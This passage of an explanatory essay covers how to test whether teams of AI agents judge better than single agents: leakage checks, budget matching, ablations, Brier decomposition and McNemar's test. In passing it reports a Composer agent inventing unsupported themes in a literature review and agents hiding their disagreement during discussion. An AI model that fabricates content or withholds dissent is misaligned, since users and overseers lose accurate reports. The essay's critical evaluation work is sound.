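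Keeping the evidence from a reviewer is sensible, because a reviewer who knows that the evidence exists may not notice that the draft fails to present it. The Corroborator matters more for truth, because it compares the draft with documents that the Composer didn't write. This makes its check partly external, although the check can only be as good as the documents the user provides.

Across 474 tasks, the Corroborator examined 733 documents and classed 52% as fabricated, meaning they contained at least one claim that the sources didn't support. Waites argues that the nearly even split indicates genuine quality control. But a Corroborator that classed documents at random, with equal odds, would also produce a nearly even split. Measuring its accuracy would require planting false claims in some drafts and counting how many it caught, and how many sound drafts it rejected. An unsupported claim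 can still be true. The Corroborator rejected six drafts in a row about the system itself, partly because they described real features that the documentation didn't cover.

Waites also reports that quality improved by 79%, or about 25 points out of 100, after an average of 4.3 rounds. The Critic awarded these points, and the system kept revising a draft until its score reached 85. This stopping rule can produce an apparent improvement by itself. Suppose the Critic gave every draft a score of 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90 at random. The first score would average 70 and the last would always be 90, so quality would appear to improve by 20 points after an average of five rounds. The real Critic may well be much better than this, but we can't tell from the reported improvement.

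One task shows how the two reviewers can work together. A user asked for a literature review, but the only source was a raw list of search results. The Composer first invented themes, and the Corroborator blocked the draft. Two rounds later, the Composer submitted an honest list of the papers, which the Critic scored 28 because it wasn't what the user had asked for. The Composer then refused to invent a synthesis and suggested four alternatives, and the Critic scored this response 85. However, the agents had access to Waites's theory of institutional design, which may have influenced them, and the Critic praised the refusal as "institutional design working correctly". Waites acknowledges this problem and mentions an earlier case in which an agent without access to the theory made similar progress.

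All the agents ran on Claude 4.5 models, so separating their information did not remove their shared preferences. People also supervised the system throughout, and Waites presents the results as a reason to run controlled experiments rather than as proof. The reviews are cheap, at an average of $0.29 per completed document. Kirgis and colleagues' experts needed days for each review, which is partly why their study covers only two papers.

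### When outside outcomes mislead

External outcomes can also mislead, because a sound judgement can turn out badly by chance, as in forecasting. A single outcome is therefore weak evidence of competence.

Selective reporting makes lucky results look like evidence of competence. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. If a weak paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has an 89% chance of at least one acceptance. An announcement that conference reviewers accepted an AI system's paper is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many papers the developer submitted.

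The leukaemia result is similarly uncertain because Co-Scientist's three successes came from only five drugs. If 30% of plausible cancer drugs inhibit leukaemia cells in a dish, at least three out of five will do so 16% of the time by chance. We would need to know the true percentage to say how impressive the result is.

An early outcome may also be the wrong one to rely on. Binimetinib, the most potent of those three drugs, inhibited most of the leukaemia cells at very low doses, but in an earlier clinical trial it had done little for patients whose leukaemia had resisted other treatments. Co-Scientist suggested it for patients starting treatment, so that trial doesn't refute its suggestion, but only another trial could confirm it.

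That could take years. Forecasting tournaments avoid such waits by choosing questions that settle within days or months, but a medical team can't choose how long a disease takes to respond. Co-Scientist's experiments used Gemini 2.0 models, and Google has released several generations since. By the time a trial of binimetinib produced results, hardly anyone would still be using the system whose judgement it tested.

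## How to design a test of collective judgement

Many organisations have old cases with known answers, so someone choosing between a team of agents and a single agent this month can test both on those cases without waiting years for a clinical trial. Suppose the shop has records of 200 server failures, and a technician's bench test identified the faulty part each time. The owner can give the logs to the four agents and to a single agent, withhold the technician's findings, and then check both sets of answers against them.

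### Write down the claim first

The owner should start with a claim that the results could prove false, such as "On our server failures, four agents that discuss the logs for two rounds name the faulty part more often than one agent with the same budget." This claim specifies the task, the group's procedure, the measure and the standard of comparison. She should also write down the smallest gain that would make a team worth running, because the number of cases she needs depends on it.

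A researcher who chooses the standard of comparison after seeing the results can easily find one that the team beats. *PACE* reviews published experiments that compared teams both with one answer from a single agent and with a vote among several such answers. Teams beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those they did not beat the vote.

Vague predictions cause a similar problem. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, compared five ways of organising agents on 100 prediction-market questions, and published their predictions before running the experiment. In one design, agents revised their forecasts until they roughly agreed. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov correctly predicted that this design would be bad at distinguishing events that happen from events that don't. They also predicted a very low calibration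 error "relative to the convergence point". The design had the largest calibration error of the five, but they still counted the whole prediction as upheld. If they had predicted a smaller error than that of another named design, nobody could have disputed the result.

### Choose cases that the agents can't know or influence

Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish two ways answers can leak into a test. The answer may be in a model's training data, or the material the model reads during the test may contain information from after the event. The shop can avoid the first by using failures that happened after every model in the test was released, and the second by removing log entries made after the failure, such as an order for a new disk.

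An easy way to check for leaked answers is to ask the agents the same questions without the evidence. Tao and colleagues did this with their four forecasting models, and none beat a constant forecast of 50%. If the shop's agents can name the faulty part without the logs more often than someone who always names the most common faulty part, the answers have probably leaked.

The agents must also have no influence over the answer used to check their judgement. An incident report they wrote themselves can't supply that answer, and for new failures the technician should test the parts before seeing the agents' verdict.

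A tester without suitable records can write new questions. *DeliberationBench* (2026) has 270 questions with manually researched answers, and 77% of them are of medium or high difficulty. Hard questions are useful because a question that both the single agent and the group get right doesn't show which is better. But the tester shouldn't pick questions because the single agent got them wrong. An agent that guesses between two possible answers will miss about half the questions. If the tester keeps only those, that agent scores zero, while another agent that also guesses will score about 50%.

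*The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) tests groups only on cases that a single model judged correctly with all the evidence. This is a good way to find failures of discussion, but it biases the comparison against groups, because no group can beat a baseline of 100%. For a fair comparison, the shop should use all its recent failures or a random sample of them, and check that the sample includes enough cases in which the usual cause was not the real one.

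### Match the budgets

Four agents that answer once and revise twice write 12 responses, and they also have to read one another's messages. *PACE* gives a formula for the number of separate answers that one agent could write with the same number of tokens. For *K* agents and *T* rounds (counting the opening answers as a round), it is

*KT* + (*T* − 1) × *K*(*K* − 1) × *r*

where *r* is the share of an answer's token cost that comes from writing it, as opposed to reading the question. If *r* is one half, the shop's team costs as much as 12 + 2 × 12 × 0.5 = 24 separate answers. The single agent could spend this on a vote among 24 answers or on longer reasoning. The owner should try both on practice cases and enter the better one in the test.

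*PACE* lists six resources that a tester might match: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of independent answers, and the use of outside tools. Hardly any test can match all six, so the tester should say in advance which ones matter. Unequal budgets can still give a clear result when the team uses more and does no better, because the team has then shown no gain from working together. If the team uses more and does better, the cause could be either the teamwork or the extra computation.

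Thinking tokens are hard to count. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* treats the counts reported by model providers as unreliable, so it gives each system the same token allowance instead. But systems may use much less than their allowance. By one count, a Gemini 2.5 Flash agent allowed 10,000 thinking tokens used about 1,270. A tester who sets equal limits should therefore also report how much the provider charged for each system's run.

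Nechepurenko and Shuvalov fix the model, the tools and the length of each response, but let total computation vary because they regard a design's token use as part of the design. That suits a buyer comparing designs by price and quality, but it can't show that coordination caused a gain.

### Record every answer before the agents meet

For each case, the tester should do the following:

1. Ask each agent separately for an answer and a probability that it is right. Save these and take a majority vote.
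2. Let the agents discuss the case, and save every message.
3. After each round, ask each agent privately what it now believes. Do this in a copy of its session, so that the question can't affect the discussion.
4. Save the group's verdict.
5. In fresh sessions, have each agent reconsider its first answer the same number of times without seeing anyone else's.
6. Run the single agent with the matched budget.

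The gain from aggregation is the difference in accuracy between the average first answer and a vote on those answers. The gain from deliberation, which can be negative, is the difference between that vote and the group's final verdict. After two rounds of debate, Choi and colleagues' groups did better on average than a single agent but worse than a vote on their first answers, so anyone comparing them only with the single agent would wrongly credit the debate with a gain.

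The same comparison can also favour discussion. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), groups of three agents gave estimates, discussed them and agreed on a figure. In all four subject areas, the agreed figure had a lower error than the mean of the group's opening estimates.

The fifth step matters because agents change their answers even without communicating. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), groups that started with a wrong majority ended up unanimous on that answer 76% of the time. Without communication, this happened 54% of the time with one model and 43% with another, so discussion added 22 and 33 points. Discussion also seemed to improve accuracy by about three points when the program counted unreadable first answers as wrong, but after correcting for this, the gain with Qwen was 1.2 points. Testers should read a sample of the answers the program could not read before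 trusting any comparison.

Private answers show whether agents hide their disagreement. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) models a group in which discussion can overturn a wrong majority only if agents withhold dissent less often than

γ ÷ (γ + *a*)

where γ is the net rate at which agents correct themselves and *a* is the rate at which they come to believe an answer because they have stated it. If γ is 0.1 and *a* is 0.3, the limit is 25%. The paper also found that telling agents not to withhold dissent increased the gain from discussion, so a tester who finds a lot of hidden disagreement has an easy remedy to try.

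### Change one thing and run the cases again

To find out where a group's accuracy comes from, the tester can change one feature at a time and repeat the test on the same cases.

| Change | If accuracy holds | If accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|
| Replace every member with a copy of the best one | The other models added nothing | The other models supplied something the best one lacked |
| Give the decisive fact to a different member | The group uses the fact whoever has it | The group listens to some members more than others |
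| Plant a confident false claim | Members check claims or discount them | Members treat confidence as evidence |
| Remove the outside checker | Members can recognise a right answer | The checker was doing the recognising |

A test can replace a team's weaker members with copies of its best member. If accuracy rises, the weaker members were holding the best one back. Copies of a weak member would be less useful, because a fall in accuracy might only show that the member is weak. Team size is worth varying too. Pappu and colleagues tried teams of two, four and eight, and larger teams fell further short of their expert. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found little difference between three agents and five on a logic task.

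The shop could move the decisive fact, the disk's error log, from the hardware agent to the network agent, or to whichever agent speaks last. Unlike in HiddenBench, a fact known to only one agent should be misleading in half of the cases, so that a group can't do well by believing whatever only one member says.

If a group does well when each agent has only some of the facts, the tester should check whether the agents' messages caused the success. *PACE* describes a control in which agents receive placebo messages whose content doesn't match the case. In its experiment with divided facts, debate beat a vote that had a smaller budget, but did worse than both the placebo version and random guessing among the four options. Debate's advantage over the vote was therefore no evidence that the agents had pooled their facts.

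The tester can have one agent falsely announce that a technician has tested a disk and found it sound. In other cases, the same agent should make true claims in the same tone. A group that accepts 80% of the true claims and 75% of the false ones is hardly distinguishing between them, nor is a group that rejects nearly all of both. Another member should be able to check some of the false claims in its own log.

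If the agents normally check a diagnosis by running a repair and seeing whether the server recovers, the tester can ask for their diagnosis before they try anything.

The most direct test of truth-tracking is to change the evidence that decides a case and check whether the group's verdict changes to match. The owner makes two versions of the case that differ only in that evidence. In one, the disk's errors rise before the failure, so the group should blame the disk. In the other, the disk's log is clean and the server's memory fills up after the update, so the group should blame the update.

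The score is the share of pairs in which the group gets both versions right. A group that always blames the update gets half of the versions right but none of the pairs. A group that is right on 75% of the versions may get anywhere from 50% to 75% of the pairs right, so accuracy alone does not determine the score. The owner should also change something irrelevant, such as the server's name, in a third version. If this changes the verdict too, the verdict is unstable rather than responsive to the evidence.

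A group that fails this test may be giving the answer its underlying model would have given anyway. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, agents started with different evidence and positions, but the group's majority matched the model's direct answer about 65% to 76% of the time. Some of those answers were presumably right, so the informative cases are those where the evidence points away from the model's usual answer.

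### Report more than accuracy

The owner should report how often the agents were unanimous and how often their unanimous answers were right. She should do this for both the first and final answers, since discussion can produce unanimity without adding evidence. She can also use the first answers to calculate the effective number of votes. She should separately count the cases in which an agent gave no answer, because ignoring a question, as most agents did in the Superminds Test, is a different problem from answering it wrongly.

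The tester should also report how often the group overruled a correct minority. Suppose that in 50 of the 200 failures only a minority of the first answers were correct, and the group adopted the correct answer in 15 of them. It then overruled a correct minority in the other 35, or 70%. The tester should also report how often the group abandoned a correct majority, because a group that gives in to every dissenter would never overrule a correct minority but would often abandon a correct majority.

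If the agents give probabilities, the Brier score can be split into three parts, using a method that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973. The tester sorts the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. Bin *k* has *nₖ* of the *N* forecasts, an average forecast of *fₖ*, and a share *oₖ* of events that happened. If *o* is the share of all the events that happened, then

Brier score = uncertainty + reliability − resolution

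- Uncertainty = *o*(1 − *o*)
- Reliability = Σ (*nₖ* ÷ *N*)(*fₖ* − *oₖ*)²
- Resolution = Σ (*nₖ* ÷ *N*)(*oₖ* − *o*)²

The split is exact if all the forecasts in a bin are the same. Uncertainty depends only on the questions. Reliability here means calibration error, so lower is better, unlike with List's positive and negative reliability. Higher resolution is better.

Suppose a group gives 50 disks an 80% chance of failing and 35 of them fail. It gives another 50 a 20% chance, and 15 of them fail. Half of all the disks fail, so uncertainty is 0.25. Each bin's forecast is off by ten percentage points, so reliability is 0.1² = 0.01. The bins' failure rates of 70% and 30% are each 20 points from the overall rate, so resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. The Brier score is 0.25 + 0.01 − 0.04 = 0.22.

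The owner could remove the calibration error by reading "80%" as 70% and "20%" as 30%. No such adjustment would raise the resolution, because the group still could not tell which of the first 50 disks will survive.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's results show how the split can help locate a problem. All three designs below used three agents running on Claude Opus 4.6.

| Design | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution | Cost per question |
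|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate forecasts, then combined | 0.159 | 0.020 | 0.110 | $0.10 |
| Debate | 0.170 | 0.020 | 0.100 | $0.23 |
| Revision until agreement | 0.181 | 0.026 | 0.094 | $0.10 |

Debate and separate forecasts were equally well calibrated, so debate's worse score came from lower resolution. On one question about the price of oil, the separate forecasts gave a combined probability of 58% to an event that happened, while the debating agents settled on 12%.

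These differences may be due to chance, though. No two designs differed significantly in their Brier scores, and the split of those scores into components is even less certain. With 100 questions in ten bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an expected reliability of about 0.017 from luck, which is close to all the values in the table. A tester with a few hundred questions or fewer should use fewer bins and check whether the pattern holds with a different number of them.

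Debate cost more than twice as much as combining separate forecasts, and there was no sign that it did better. Many researchers don't report costs. Xu and colleagues cite an audit of benchmark papers in which none of the eight papers on agents reported how much the agents cost to run.

### Analyse the results in pairs

Suppose the shop's test produces these results:

| | Single agent right | Single agent wrong |
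|---|---|---|
| Team right | 110 | 30 |
| Team wrong | 18 | 42 |

The team is right on 140 failures (70%) and the single agent on 128 (64%), a gap of six points. The 152 cases with the same result for both don't show which is better, so McNemar's test, the standard method for paired results of this kind, uses only the other 48. If the team and the single agent were equally good, each of these would be as likely to go one way as the other, like 48 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 18, in either direction, is

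2 × Σ (*k* = 30 to 48) C(48, *k*) ÷ 2⁴⁸ ≈ 0.11

This p-value is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The team would have needed to win 32 of the 48 to get below it. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −1 to +13 points, so the team may be much better than the single agent or very slightly worse.

A small test can give a clearer result if the split is more uneven. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains McNemar's test with an example of 20 problems. Only the first method is right on eight of them and only the second is right on one, which gives a p-value of about 0.04.

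To plan a larger test, the owner can use a formula that Kotawala (2026) sets out in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*. If *d* is the share of cases on which exactly one system is right, and δ is the true gap, the number of cases needed is

*N* = (1.96 + *z*)² × (*d* − δ²) ÷ δ²

where *z* is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the gap and 1.28 for a 90% chance. Here *d* is 48 ÷ 200, or 0.24.

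| True gap | Cases for an 80% chance | Cases for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | about 2,090 | about 2,790 |
| 6 points | about 515 | about 690 |
| 10 points | about 180 | about 240 |

If the true gap is six points, the shop needs about 515 cases, or 690 to be safer. But the observed gap may be partly luck, so the owner should plan around the smallest gain that would justify a team, which she wrote down at the start. If that gain was ten points, 200 cases were enough, but if it was three, she needs ten times as many, which a small shop may never have.

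Some common mistakes make a result look more certain than it is. If the owner keeps adding failures to the first 200 until the p-value falls below 0.05, she is more likely to get a positive result by chance. She should instead collect a new sample of a fixed size. Using a sample-size calculator meant for unpaired results is also risky, because Kotawala shows that a common way of adapting its output to paired results gives about half the number of cases needed.

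Related cases provide less evidence than separate ones. If ten disks from the same faulty batch failed, an agent that diagnoses one correctly will probably diagnose them all. Kotawala found that four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the MMLU-Pro top ten were too small for the benchmark to measure reliably. The number rose to six after allowing for similarities between questions on the same subject. Running the agents several times on the same failures reduces the effect of randomness in their answers, but it doesn't add new failures.

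### Limits

Test cases are tidier than real work. The shop's owner knows which logs matter because the technician has already found the fault, so she may leave out thousands of entries that the agents would otherwise have to search. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* warns that researchers have mostly evaluated teams on tasks that need no interaction with an environment, where early mistakes have less chance to build up. To reduce this problem, the shop can have the agents diagnose new failures as they happen, with full logs, while the technician works separately. That takes longer, and the owner can no longer choose a balanced set of cases or reverse a fact in one of them.

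A developer may also update or withdraw one of the models in a team, and the old score then applies to a team that no longer exists. The owner can't rely on repeating the test with the old failures if the new model may have seen them in training. If she uses new failures, she can't tell whether a different score comes from the model or from the cases unless she runs both versions of the team on them while both are available.

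Some questions have no answer to score against. For example, the owner may ask the agents whether to replace all her servers this year. The answer depends partly on how much risk she wants to take, and she will never see what would have happened if she had chosen differently. She can still check the factual claims in their advice, such as how often disks of that age fail, and present the same evidence again in a different order. If the group then reverses its advice, she has a good reason not to rely on it, though advice that stays the same may still be wrong.
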